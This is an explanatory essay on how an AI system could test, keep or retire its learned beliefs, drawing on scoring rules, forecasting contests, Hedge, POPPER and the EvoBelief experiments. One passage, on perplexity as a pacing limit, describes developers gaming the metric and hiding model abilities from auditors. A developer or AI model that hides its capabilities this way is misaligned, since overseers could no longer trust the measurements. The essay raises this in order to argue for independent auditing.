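Most of the past is useless by this measure. For the coin with an unknown chance of landing heads, for example, only the counts of heads and tails matter, not the order of the tosses. When the number of tosses doubles from 64 to 128, the record gets 64 entries longer, but its predictive information about a long future grows by only about half a bit. For a process with *K* unknown numbers, predictive information grows roughly as (*K*/2) log₂ *N*, where *N* is the number of observations. In simpler processes it stops growing, and in richer ones, where there is always more structure to find, it can grow as a power of *N*.

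With this definition, nobody has to choose the questions a filter uses to judge beliefs, but the questions then depend on what is in the data stream. If a camera at the depot films a bus that passes every hour, the timetable is valuable predictive information, even if no one cares about buses. A system that has to compress its memory would have good reason to keep the timetable and drop the bridge closure.

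A fourth approach keeps only what planning needs. Christopher Grimm and colleagues defined this precisely in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They start from a set of policies, which are rules for choosing actions, and a set of value functions, which estimate the future reward from each situation. Two world models are *value equivalent* if updating any of those estimates under any of those policies gives the same result with either model. A model can meet this standard without predicting what anything will look like. MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, is similar. Its learned model predicts rewards, promising moves and the likely final result, but it isn't trained to reproduce the board or the screen.

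A delivery planner built like this might have a single internal state for "bad morning" that covers both rain and snow, if both cause the same delays. That would stop working if the firm bought snow chains, because the planner would then need to distinguish snow from rain. Grimm and colleagues show that the more policies and value functions a model has to work for, the fewer models qualify. A model that has to work for all of them must get all the effects of every action right.

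The four standards treat the same beliefs quite differently:

| Belief | Log score on lateness | Information about the future | Value to current decisions | Value equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain delays trucks | Keep | Keep | Keep if an early start costs between £20 and £80 | Keep the effect on costs, perhaps without any idea of rain |
| A closure stops the route | Nearly worthless | Nearly worthless | Keep | Keep if detours are among the planned actions |
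| A bus passes every hour | Discard | Keep | Discard | Discard |
| Rain differs from snow | Discard if the delays are equal | Keep | Discard until a decision depends on it | Merge the two |

For a system with one narrow job, the most sensible standard is how much a belief improves the system's decisions. Nobody can list the decisions people will bring to a general-purpose assistant, so a proper score over a broad set of questions is safer there, along with separate protection for beliefs about rare disasters.

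### Predicting text as a yardstick

Developers of language models already have a prediction score that covers a huge range of subjects. This score, *perplexity*, measures how well a model predicts the tokens (words or pieces of words) in text it hasn't seen. If a model gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens that actually come next, it loses 1, 2 and 3 bits, an average of 2. Its perplexity is 2² = 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Perplexity is the log score in another form, and lower is better. Researchers also call the average loss *pretraining loss*, because they measure it after the first stage of training.

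Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI developers use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. The post included OpenAI's own figures. Developers would agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The proposal concerns whole models rather than single beliefs, but if text prediction captured most of what matters in a model, a belief filter could use it too, without anyone having to choose questions.

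Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. The largest is that loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and receive rewards. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have losses between about 0.902 and 0.904, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than any of them, with a loss of about 0.876, but scores 137, lower than o1 and o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more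 capable.

The same pattern appears in models whose weights anyone can download. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models that predicted text equally well, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half the progress (52%, with a 95% interval of 35 to 75%) didn't show up in perplexity, the measure of text prediction. Whether this holds for the leading closed models is uncertain.

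Perplexity is also easy to manipulate. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, describe a model that never outputs the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any test text containing a Z. Kaplan's second drawback is similar. As 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarised it, a developer could make a model's loss look worse with almost no effort, without weakening the model. The third is that limiting pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of unintended behaviour.

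In a belief filter the temptation is the opposite, because anyone who wants to keep a belief will want it to score well. The defence is the same, which is to have someone independent check how the score was produced. Larsen and colleagues suggest using auditors who read the training code and data, and who give a model extra training to bring out abilities its developer may have hidden. They still favour the proposal as one part of a wider system of limits.

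Comparing scores is hard even when everyone is honest. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that results depend on how a model splits text into tokens and on its training data, and that OpenAI admits it has little held-out text. The choice of text may matter less than expected for ranking whole models. When Ivanov corrected for differences in tokens and compared web pages, code and a miscellaneous mix, the main result hardly changed, though scores on individual collections agreed less well.

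For single beliefs, the choice of text matters far more. Suppose one token in a million depends on whether a certain bridge is open. If a model goes from 50% to 99% confidence in the right answer, its average loss falls by about a millionth of a bit, which no ordinary test would detect. Common phrases and popular errors come up much more often. Pachocki's own list of difficulties, as Larsen and colleagues report it, includes the gap between perplexity and any evaluation people could act on. It also includes the fact that some text is unpredictable and nobody knows the floor, the lowest loss a model could reach. In the delivery example, we know the floor is 0.72 bits for a system that knows only about rain, but only because we made up the probabilities.

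Perplexity is a useful check on a model as a whole. A sharp rise after a round of filtering would suggest that the filter had damaged the model. But perplexity can't show whether to keep a particular belief.

### What forecasting contests measure

Contests on real events come closer to what a filter needs, because the questions are about the world and the answers don't exist yet. AI systems now do very well in them. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. In summer 2026 the professionals won by 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 93% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap was 20 points.

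The best individual forecasters are still human. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer comparison, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. Pooling more bots didn't help, and a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points.

Other contests show similar results. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in July the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its benchmark. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people, but has since changed position. Much of the bots' advantage comes from how much research they can do. One read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and followed Vatican newsletters for a question about the Pope's travels.

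These results show that a system can forecast well enough for filtering to be practical, but they are much weaker evidence about which of its beliefs are good. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes a typical AI forecaster as an ordinary leading model inside a program that guides it through a long research process. If the forecaster wins, its success may be due to the model's beliefs, the web pages it found or the program's instructions. To find out what one belief contributed, someone would have to run the forecaster again without that belief.

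Alexander also met a founder who said an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. Even if the claim is true, profit is an odd measure for filtering beliefs. A trader makes money only by knowing something the market price doesn't already reflect, so a true belief that everyone shares earns nothing. Profit is therefore another measure of marginal predictive value, relative to what the whole market already believes.

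Contests also leave out many questions that a filter would need. Questions in a seasonal contest must have public answers within a few months, which excludes the slow wear of a bridge and the firm's private delivery records. Contests favour questions on which informed people disagree, so they hardly test the ordinary knowledge that most plans rely on, such as whether shops will open on Monday. Very rare events seldom happen during a season. Questions about what would have happened under a different choice usually have no observable answer, and some claims have no testable consequences.

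De Neufville adds that people can rarely decide what to do from a single probability. They also need to know why an outcome is likely and what would change it. A forecast of 0.8 that a truck will be late is more useful if the firm knows that the cause is rain, because an early start might help.

### Writing the definition down

The delivery firm will therefore have to run a small contest of its own. Its definition of "useful for prediction" might look like this:

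- The score is the log score in bits. The system may not state a probability below 0.001 or above 0.999, so that one bad day costs at most ten bits.
- The question is whether the day's truck arrives late, and every working day counts once. What drivers write in the logbook doesn't count.
- The system forecasts at 6 a.m. for the same day, over the next 12 months, with at most five minutes of computing.
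- To measure a belief, the firm removes it, keeps all the others, lets the system relearn its probabilities, and compares the scores. After retiring a belief it measures the remaining ones again.
- Beliefs about events that could cost more than £10,000 in a day go on a separate list. The firm judges these by the money they could save, and a year without such an event doesn't count against them.

Another firm could reasonably choose differently on every line. But a firm has to keep its choices fixed until the test is over, because anyone free to change the weights could make almost any belief pass or fail. For example, counting each closure day 140 times would make the bridge belief look as valuable as the one about rain.

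## Testing beliefs and deciding which to keep

Once the delivery firm has fixed its measure, it can test the belief about rain. It needs a *held-out test*, meaning one whose outcome could not have shaped the belief. Checking last year's delivery records would be quickest, but the system learned the belief from those records. If last year's wet mornings happened to coincide with roadworks, that coincidence may have produced the belief, and the same records would now confirm it. The firm can instead keep some records back before the system learns from the rest, or wait for new deliveries.

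### What makes a test fair

A fair test also needs a pass mark set in advance. The firm already has one for the rain belief, and a worthless belief would reach it by chance in only about one test in 100. But if the system tests 100 worthless beliefs, there is about a 63% chance that at least one will pass and look just like a real discovery.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* describes a study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail-biting, and found several high correlations. With so many pairs, some high correlations were likely to turn up by chance. A belief picked out this way needs a second test on new data.

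Language models are hard to test on unseen questions, because their training data may include much of the internet and already contain the answers. This is a particular problem in a *backtest*, where a forecaster answers questions about past events as if they had not happened yet. *The New Quant* (2025), a survey of language models in finance, warns that a model can draw on memorised outcomes even without access to documents from after the forecast date. It recommends strict publication cut-offs for each test period, training data filtered by date, and explanations that cite only evidence published before the forecast.

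Outcomes can also leak through the choice of questions, as Paleka, Goel and colleagues describe in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025). Suppose someone builds a backtest in 2026 from questions asked in 2024 that now have answers. "Will the bridge collapse before 2030?" can be included only if the bridge has already collapsed, because nobody could confirm a "no" until 2030. A forecaster could use this to answer "yes" correctly without any information about the bridge. Paleka and colleagues therefore recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could be confirmed by the time of the backtest.

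Search engines also leak outcomes, even with a date filter. In one of their examples, a filtered search returned an article about how the US Electoral College works, which was relevant to the query only because of what happened on 6 January 2021. Its inclusion in the results therefore hinted at the outcome, even though its text didn't. Testing on future deliveries avoids all these leaks, but the firm has to wait for the outcomes.

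### Predicting a result or fitting one already known

The firm might ask whether a belief deserves any credit for fitting last year's records, since they are a lot of evidence to ignore. Philosophers have argued about this since the nineteenth century. William Whewell thought a theory could not correctly predict a surprising result by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes were suited to impressing "the ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes thought it didn't matter whether a theory was proposed before or after the evidence was found. He thought theories proposed beforehand only seem stronger because people usually had some other reason for proposing them.

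Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that fitting a theory to known data is a poor method only when it fails to guard against *overfitting*, which means matching the accidents in the data as well as the underlying pattern. In their main example, one scientist, Penny, proposes a theory after seeing part of the data and accurately predicts the rest, while another, Annie, sees all the same data before proposing hers. If we know nothing else about the theories, Penny's success is a reason to trust hers more, because an overfitted theory would probably have predicted badly. If both propose the same theory, it makes no difference that only Penny made predictions.

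It also makes no difference if we can measure the risk of overfitting directly. Hitchcock and Sober use a formula from the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which estimates how well a model will predict new data:

score = ln *P*(data given the best-fitting version of the model) − *k*,

where *k* is the number of adjustable numbers in the model. Suppose Penny's model of lateness has two, the chance of lateness on rainy days and on dry days. Annie's has ten, because she estimates both chances separately for each of the five working days. If the day of the week makes no difference, Annie's eight extra numbers will still improve the fit to the old data by about 4 on average, because they can match accidents. On the same amount of new data, they will make the fit about 4 worse. The old data therefore overstate the advantage of Annie's model by 8, which is exactly what subtracting *k* corrects.

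Fitting a hypothesis to data sometimes carries little risk. Hitchcock and Sober imagine Marsha, who lays a tape measure across her desk, reads 150 centimetres, and concludes that the desk is between 149 and 151 centimetres wide. Her hypothesis is well supported even though she built it to fit the observation. Similarly, the firm can use last year's records to estimate how often trucks are late in the rain, provided it has independent reason to think that rain affects delays.

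Correct predictions count for most when the pattern in the data is hard to see. In an example from the philosopher Patrick Maher, one person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the random-looking results, and says the next toss will be heads. Another person correctly predicts all 99 tosses in advance and also says the next will be heads. Most people would trust only the second person, who seems to have a reliable method. But the philosopher Marc Lange pointed out that this difference in trust nearly disappears if the tosses strictly alternate between heads and tails, because then anyone can see the pattern.

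A belief in a network's weights is more like the random-looking sequence, because nobody can see how training produced it or count the adjustable numbers that went into it. Douglas and Magnus (2013) argue similarly about human science in *State of the field* that prediction might matter little to someone who knew the theory and the evidence perfectly, but no scientist does. The firm should therefore use the old records to form beliefs and estimate their probabilities, and use new deliveries to decide which beliefs to keep.

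### Reweighting rival beliefs

When the results come in, the firm needs a rule for acting on them. Bayes' theorem provides one: multiply the odds between two beliefs by how much more probable one of them made the results. Suppose one belief gives lateness on rainy days a probability of 0.8 and a rival gives it 0.5. Over the next ten rainy days, the truck is late eight times. The probabilities of that record are

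0.8⁸ × 0.2² = 0.00671 under the first belief, and

0.5¹⁰ = 0.00098 under the second.

The ratio is about 6.9 to 1. If the firm thought the two beliefs equally likely beforehand, the first now has a probability of 0.87. If the first belief had started at 0.1, it would now be at 0.43. The log score gives the same ratio, because the first belief's total over the ten days is 2.78 bits better and 2^2.78 is about 6.9.

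This rule suits beliefs about chances, because one punctual truck on a rainy day lowers a belief's probability without refuting it. Its weakness is that the probabilities of the rivals on the list must add up to 1, even if all of them are wrong. Suppose rain makes the truck late 70% of the time, but the only beliefs on the list are 80% and 50%. After 140 late trucks in 200, the odds favour 80% over 50% by about 50,000 to 1, so the system would be almost certain of a wrong belief.

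One remedy is to add a rival belief that starts with every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. On the same 200 days, it would beat the 0.8 belief by about 23 to 1, a sign that the firm's original list was too short. But no practical list contains every possibility, and someone still has to choose the starting probabilities.

### Hedge

The Hedge algorithm, which the computer scientists Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published in 1997, does not need any of the rivals to be right. Each rival starts with the same weight, and the system forecasts with the weighted average of their forecasts. After every round, it updates each weight:

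new weight = old weight × e^(−*ηℓ*).

Here *ℓ* is the rival's loss in that round, from 0 to 1, and *η* is a learning rate that controls how quickly the weights change. The Brier score can be used as the loss.

*Regret* is the system's total loss minus that of the best single rival, which nobody could have identified in advance. With *N* rivals and *T* rounds, the regret is at most

(ln *N*)/*η* + *ηT*/8.

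The first term is large when the learning rate is low, because the system takes too long to favour the best rival, and the second is large when the rate is high, because the system overreacts to single rounds. The bound is smallest at *η* = √(8 ln *N* / *T*), where it equals √(*T* ln *N* / 2). For 100 rivals and 1,000 rounds, *η* is about 0.19 and the bound is about 48 units of loss, or less than 0.05 a round. This bound holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one that an opponent chose to make the system perform badly.

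This guarantee requires slow learning. With *η* at 0.19, the ten rainy days would shift the weights to only 1.2 to 1 in favour of the 0.8 belief, compared with 6.9 to 1 under Bayes. If the firm uses the log score as the loss and sets *η* to 1, Hedge becomes the Bayesian rule. The regret then never exceeds log₂ *N* bits (6.6 bits for 100 rivals), no matter how many rounds there are.

The rivals can also be whole versions of the system, each holding a different selection of beliefs. The number of selections grows as quickly as it does with Shapley values, but going from 10 beliefs to 20 raises the bound over 1,000 rounds only from 59 to 83. Comparing whole versions accounts for beliefs that are useful only together, like those about the truck's route and the roadworks, although running every version may take too much computation.

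Hedge guarantees only that the system does nearly as well as the best of the rival beliefs, so if they are all bad, the forecasts will be bad too. It can also be slow to adapt. If the town rebuilds the bridge and traffic changes, the belief that suits the new conditions may have lost so much weight that it takes months to recover. A common fix is to give every belief a small minimum share of the weight.

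### Limiting how often false beliefs pass

Some beliefs have no rival that assigns its own probabilities, so the system can only compare them with the possibility that there is no effect. The usual way to test such a belief is to calculate a *p-value*, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no effect. Repeated testing raises the chance of accepting a false belief. If the system runs up to five independent tests and accepts the belief as soon as one gives a p-value below 0.1, it will accept a false belief 41% of the time.

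*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system that controls this error. One language model derives a testable implication of a hypothesis and designs the test. It gets the row and column names of the available datasets but not the data, so it cannot choose a test based on its result. A checker then discards tests that aren't relevant enough to the hypothesis, and a second model writes and runs the analysis.

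POPPER turns each p-value into an *e-value*, a number that averages at most 1 when there is no effect:

*e* = *κp*^(*κ*−1), with *κ* between 0 and 1.

The system multiplies the e-values together and accepts the hypothesis once the product reaches 1/*α*, where *α* is the maximum allowed error rate. The product is like the money held by a gambler who starts with £1, bets against "no effect", and stakes everything on each new test. If there is no effect, every bet is fair or worse, so the chance of ever reaching £10 is at most one in ten. The system can therefore stop testing at any point and still keep the chance of wrongly accepting the hypothesis at or below *α*.

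In one run, POPPER tested whether the gene ZAP70 regulates production of interleukin-2, an immune system protein. With *κ* at one half, which matches the published figures, the first test gave a p-value of 1 and halved the stake to 0.5. The second gave 0.0088 and raised the stake to 2.67. The third could not be completed, which appears to have halved the stake again. The fourth gave 0.00047 and raised the stake to 30.78, above the threshold of 10.

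The ratio of 6.9 from the ten rainy days is also an e-value for testing whether the chance of a late truck in the rain is just 50%. It is below 10, so the firm would keep testing. One more late truck would multiply it by 0.8/0.5 to give about 11, enough to reject the 50% hypothesis.

With *α* at 0.1, POPPER accepted 8 to 10% of false hypotheses and 58 to 64% of true ones on three sets of problems, which Huang and colleagues created by shuffling the data. Without the checker, it accepted 30 to 34% of the false hypotheses on the two sets about genes, because irrelevant tests counted as support. Nine computational biologists who did one of the sets by hand had similar accuracy but took almost ten times as long. The results also depended on the model POPPER used, and with Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model from 2024, it accepted 78% of false hypotheses on one set.

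POPPER's guarantee applies to one hypothesis at a time. Suppose a system has 1,000 candidate beliefs, of which 100 are true, and POPPER accepts 10% of the false ones and 60% of the true ones. The system will keep 90 false beliefs and 60 true ones, so most of what it keeps will be wrong. The guarantee also assumes the models did not train on the test data. Because POPPER misses about four in ten true hypotheses, failing its test is not a good enough reason to drop a belief.

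### How EvoBelief handles a belief

EvoBelief, which Wang and colleagues published in October 2026, implements the whole procedure in a single agent. The agent stores the beliefs it learns separately from its language model, which never changes. The store starts empty, and ordinary code tracks the evidence and determines when a belief may influence the agent.

The agent forms a hypothesis when one of its predictions fails or when it notices a question whose answer would change what it does next. It predicts the result of each action beforehand, and a wrong prediction suggests that one of its beliefs is false. In Wang and colleagues' example, a chemistry agent expects compound X to be stable up to 120 °C, but finds that the compound breaks down at 100 °C. The cause may be the temperature, the heating time or the vessel, so the agent can keep several rival explanations. It can't yet rely on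 any of them in its work, but it can run an experiment to choose between them.

Evidence is passive when it comes from ordinary work that happens to test a hypothesis, such as a later task that involves heating X again. It is active when it comes from experiments, which use up actions the agent could have used for its task. The agent therefore experiments only when at least two plausible outcomes would lead to different next actions, it can't already answer the question from an established rule, and it can set up the experiment.

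Before an experiment, the agent records what each rival belief predicts and which results would count for or against it. A single measurement can then support one belief and contradict another, but a result that all of them predicted doesn't help the agent choose between them. If the condition needed for the test never occurred or the outcome was unclear, the test doesn't count for or against any of them.

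A hypothesis can become a rule that guides the agent across tasks only if it has support from at least two episodes (separate attempts at a task) and at least two different sets of objects. At least some of that support must come from a situation that the hypothesis did not influence. The surprise that suggested the hypothesis is never enough by itself, and several readings from one experiment count as one test. If the agent succeeds because it followed a rule, that success doesn't count as independent evidence for the rule.

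Counterexamples can lead the agent to narrow, demote or retire a rule. Suppose the agent has learnt that heating above 80 °C breaks down compounds X, Y and Z, and then finds that Y survives. It narrows the rule to X and Z. If Z later survives too, only X supports the rule, which is too little, so the agent demotes it. The agent stops using a demoted rule but keeps the evidence, and new support can restore the rule. The agent retires the rule only if repeated counterexamples leave it with no supporting evidence.

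### What the experiments with EvoBelief found

The first experiment used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. Wang and colleagues compared EvoBelief on 134 tasks with an otherwise similar agent that could not use learned rules. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the language model, EvoBelief completed 66.4% of tasks and the other agent 42.5%. With GPT-5.4, the figures were 76.1% and 44.8%. When both agents could look up earlier episodes, EvoBelief's lead shrank to 11 percentage points with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 22 with GPT-5.4, so a plain memory provides part of the same benefit.

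In one task, the agents had to cool a mug and put it in a cabinet. The agent without learned rules tried to cool the mug from across the kitchen, which had no effect, and it never recovered. EvoBelief had learnt from cooling bread and lettuce that it must stand at the open fridge, and it finished in ten decisions. In the Haiku run, EvoBelief produced only ten rules but used them in 707 decisions. In 82% of those decisions, the task was of a different type from the one where it had established the rule.

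Wang and colleagues also tested EvoBelief's predictions directly, on 1,500 actions from ALFWorld episodes that were not used to form the rules. EvoBelief predicted the resulting state of the world exactly right 76% of the time, compared with 66% without learned rules. On ScienceWorld, a simulated science laboratory, the figures were 64% and 60%.

The MiniGrid experiment tested whether EvoBelief could drop a rule that had stopped being true. In each series of 40 episodes, the agent had to unlock a door and lift a box in the room beyond. A red key matched the door but never opened it. The blue key worked for the first 20 episodes. After that, only the green key worked, and the agent was not told about the change. Two of the three versions had another unexpected rule.

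| Further rule | EvoBelief, before / after the change | Without learned rules, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% / 78% | 48% / 50% |
| The box lifts only if the door is shut and the agent's hands are empty | 62% / 95% | 0% / 0% |
| The key only unlocks the door, which then has to be opened with empty hands | 78% / 82% | 2% / 0% |

In one series of the version where the box lifts only with the door shut, EvoBelief retired the blue-key rule after it failed in episodes 21 and 22. The agent succeeded again in episode 24, while it was still experimenting, and established the green-key rule in episode 26. Wang and colleagues had used some of these series while developing the system, so they also ran new series of the two harder versions. EvoBelief succeeded in 69.6% of those episodes, compared with 1.3% for the agent without learned rules. EvoBelief kept an advantage when all the colours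 and rooms were renamed, so the rules did not depend on what the names suggest.

In the third experiment, called Reactor Lab, the agent had to discover a numerical law. Each reactor starts only if the agent tunes it to within 2 Hz of the right frequency, which depends on some property of a crystal. In one case, EvoBelief worked out that the frequency was about 105 times a spectrometer reading plus 107. For a crystal it had not used before, it predicted 3,309.5 Hz, and the reactor started at 3,310. EvoBelief completed 10 of the 12 normal problems and 7 of the 12 harder ones, while three other agents completed none.

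Wang and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see which mattered. In the two harder versions of MiniGrid, removing either experiments or learned rules cut success from 79% to 0.4%. Removing the evidence thresholds, so that a rule could guide the agent after one piece of supporting evidence, had little effect, with success at 68.3% without them and 69.6% with them. Wang and colleagues call this a null result. MiniGrid has no randomness, so one clear observation is usually reliable, and the experiment can't show how well the thresholds would work in a noisier setting.

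Counting supports and counterexamples would work badly for the delivery firm. Its truck is late on 35% of days, so on any two Fridays it will be late both times about 12% of the time, which could be enough to establish the belief that the truck is late on Fridays. The true belief about rain would meet a counterexample on one rainy day in five. The same difficulty may have affected the results in Reactor Lab. In five of its 24 problems, the important property was hidden in a radiation reading with random background noise, and EvoBelief found no law in any of those five. Wang and colleagues accept that chance effects require statistical tests instead of counts.

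All the experiments took place in text-based simulations, where outcomes are easy to record and a failed experiment does no damage. For real-world experiments that are expensive or impossible to undo, Wang and colleagues suggest risk limits or human approval.

### Checking that the beliefs themselves help

In *Belief-Calibrated Optimization*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent that records its beliefs does better simply because writing things down makes it more organised. In their system, a coding agent repeatedly improves the program around a language model and keeps a document of beliefs about which changes help. Before each change, it writes down the belief it is relying on and the tasks it expects to improve. Afterwards, it compares the prediction with the results and revises the document.

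In one case, the agent predicted that summarising the evidence before answering would help on tasks with long histories. Doing so fixed five tasks but broke four others, because the summary sometimes replaced a correct answer. The agent narrowed the belief and used the summary only when there was no proper answer yet. Five more tasks then passed and none got worse.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the document's content mattered by asking a fresh model to forecast the effects of 40 changes. Some forecasts used the real document, some used none, and some used a scrambled copy with the same length, format and vocabulary but false conclusions. The hit rate for improvements was 54% with the real document, 46% with the scrambled one and 44% with none. The changes came from only four runs, so the evidence is only suggestive. Anyone building a belief filter could still use the same test to separate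 the effect of the beliefs from the effect of having a well-organized document.

The versions developed with the document scored 2 to 15 percentage points higher on all five benchmarks than those developed without it, when tested on tasks the agent had not used to make improvements. Each comparison used one run per method, so the smallest differences could easily be due to chance.

### Choosing what to test next

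Testing takes time and money, so a system should avoid tests whose results it could already have worked out. AutoDiscovery, a system that searches datasets for new findings, looks for hypotheses whose results are surprising, measured by how far each result shifts a language model's stated belief. The original version always measured that shift from the model's beliefs before the search began, so it could count essentially the same finding as surprising many times.

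Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, gave the model the 25 most similar earlier findings before asking what it believed. This reduced the number of surprises by about 37%. Human experts also judged that earlier findings were already relevant to 30% of the surprising hypotheses in neuroscience and 25% in social science.

Using the updated beliefs only to reward surprising results did not improve the search. The search improved when the system also skipped hypotheses that earlier findings had largely settled, removed near-duplicates, and favoured hypotheses unlike those it had already tested. Together these changes produced 31% more findings that were still surprising given earlier results. Agarwal and colleagues warn that such a filter may also skip hypotheses that deserve a second look. The delivery firm, for example,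 could end up never retesting the rain belief after the town improves its drains, so it should schedule some repeat tests even for beliefs that seem settled.

### Why retiring is safer than deleting

A filter will sometimes reject a true belief. In one task, an agent running an early version of EvoBelief had to work out which nutrients make a seed grow. It found the correct rule, applied the nutrients, saw no plant, and retired the rule. But the rule also requires a seed in the soil, and the agent could not see whether there was one. Wang and colleagues changed the system so that a missing plant counts as a counterexample only after the agent has planted a seed and waited long enough. If a system keeps the evidence for a retired rule, someone can find this kind of mistake and restore the rule, so the system doesn't have to discover it again.

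A retired belief may also become useful again. For example, the belief that ice delays trucks will predict nothing all summer, but the firm will need it in December.

A record of false beliefs is also useful because it stops the system from proposing them again. Chen and colleagues' agent kept one refuted belief in its document for this reason. Without a record, a system could retest a false belief until it passed by luck. If a false belief has a 10% chance of passing each test, it has a 52% chance of passing at least one of seven independent tests. With a record, the system can add new evidence to the old total instead of starting from scratch.

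The firm should therefore store each retired belief with its test results, the date and the reason for retiring it. It should keep these entries out of the notes the model reads when forecasting, because a model that reads "Fridays are unlucky" may use the belief even if it is labeled as failed. Retiring a belief held in a network's weights is harder, since no one can move it to another file. The firm can have the system check its forecasts against the written record, but must then test whether the old belief still affects them.

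## Working out what was wrong when a prediction fails

Before the delivery firm retires a belief, it has to establish that the belief caused the failed prediction. Suppose the city's website lists the bridge as closed to all vehicles for the whole morning. The system believes that a closure blocks the route, so it predicts that the truck will be late, but the truck arrives on time. The belief may be false, perhaps because drivers know another way across the river. But the prediction also depended on the website being right, and the city may have postponed the work without updating the page. The on-time arrival shows that the belief or the website was wrong, or both, but not which.

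Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that physicists always test a group of hypotheses together, and that when their prediction fails, "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed". In 1951 the philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point to all beliefs, even those of mathematics and logic, and concluded that "the unit of empirical significance is the whole of science". Gershman (2018) quotes both in *How to never be wrong* and treats the problem as one of assigning credit and blame. EvoBelief's early version assigned blame to the wrong claim when it retired its true rule about plant nutrients.

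### Dividing the blame

Probability theory can help work out how much to doubt each claim. Suppose that before the truck left, the system gave its belief about closures a probability of 0.9. It gave the website's notice 0.6, because 12 of the last 20 notices had been right. This example assumes that the two claims are independent, that the truck can't arrive on time if both are true, and that an on-time arrival is equally likely in the other three cases, where one or both are false.

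| Belief about closures | Website | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Right | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | 0 |
| True | Wrong | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | 0.36 / 0.46 = 0.78 |
| False | Right | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 | 0.06 / 0.46 = 0.13 |
| False | Wrong | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 | 0.04 / 0.46 = 0.09 |

The belief falls from 0.9 to 0.78, while the claim that the website was right falls from 0.6 to 0.13. In general, if *b* is the starting probability of the belief and *h* that of the helper assumption, then

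new probability of the belief = *b* × (1 − *h*) / (1 − *b* × *h*).

Swapping *b* and *h* gives the new probability of the helper. If the system had started with 0.6 for the belief and 0.9 for the website, the same truck would have been strong evidence against the belief, lowering its probability to 0.13 and the website's only to 0.78.

The starting figures of 0.9 and 0.6 come from the philosopher Jon Dorling, who used them to reconstruct a nineteenth-century dispute about the Moon. Astronomers had observed that the Moon was gradually speeding up, and Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated that Newton's theory explained this. John Couch Adams later found a mistake in the calculation, so the same observations now contradicted the theory. Most astronomers kept the theory and gave up the helper assumption that nothing, such as tidal friction, was changing the Earth's rotation enough to matter. They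 were right, because tidal friction does slow the Earth's rotation.

Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, argues that the astronomers were also being rational. The rivals to Newton's theory mostly couldn't explain the Moon's acceleration either. Dorling estimated that only about 2% of the probability astronomers gave to rival theories went to ones that could explain it while keeping the helper. With that figure, the probability of Newton's theory falls only from 0.9 to 0.897, while the helper's falls from 0.6 to 0.003.

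The delivery firm would be in a similar position if nobody knew of another way across the river, because an on-time arrival during a real closure would then be almost as hard to explain without the belief as with it. The table compares the two situations. "Rivals do badly" means that the on-time arrival is one-fiftieth as likely if the belief is false and the website is correct as it is under the other two remaining combinations.

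| Belief and helper before | After, if rivals explain the result well | After, if rivals do badly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.78 and 0.13 | 0.90 and 0.003 |
| 0.6 and 0.9 | 0.13 and 0.78 | 0.56 and 0.07 |
| 0.9 and 0.99 | 0.08 and 0.91 | 0.75 and 0.17 |

In the bottom row, the helper starts out more probable than the belief but still takes most of the blame if rivals do badly. So the less probable claim isn't necessarily the one at fault. The system also has to account for what else could have produced the result.

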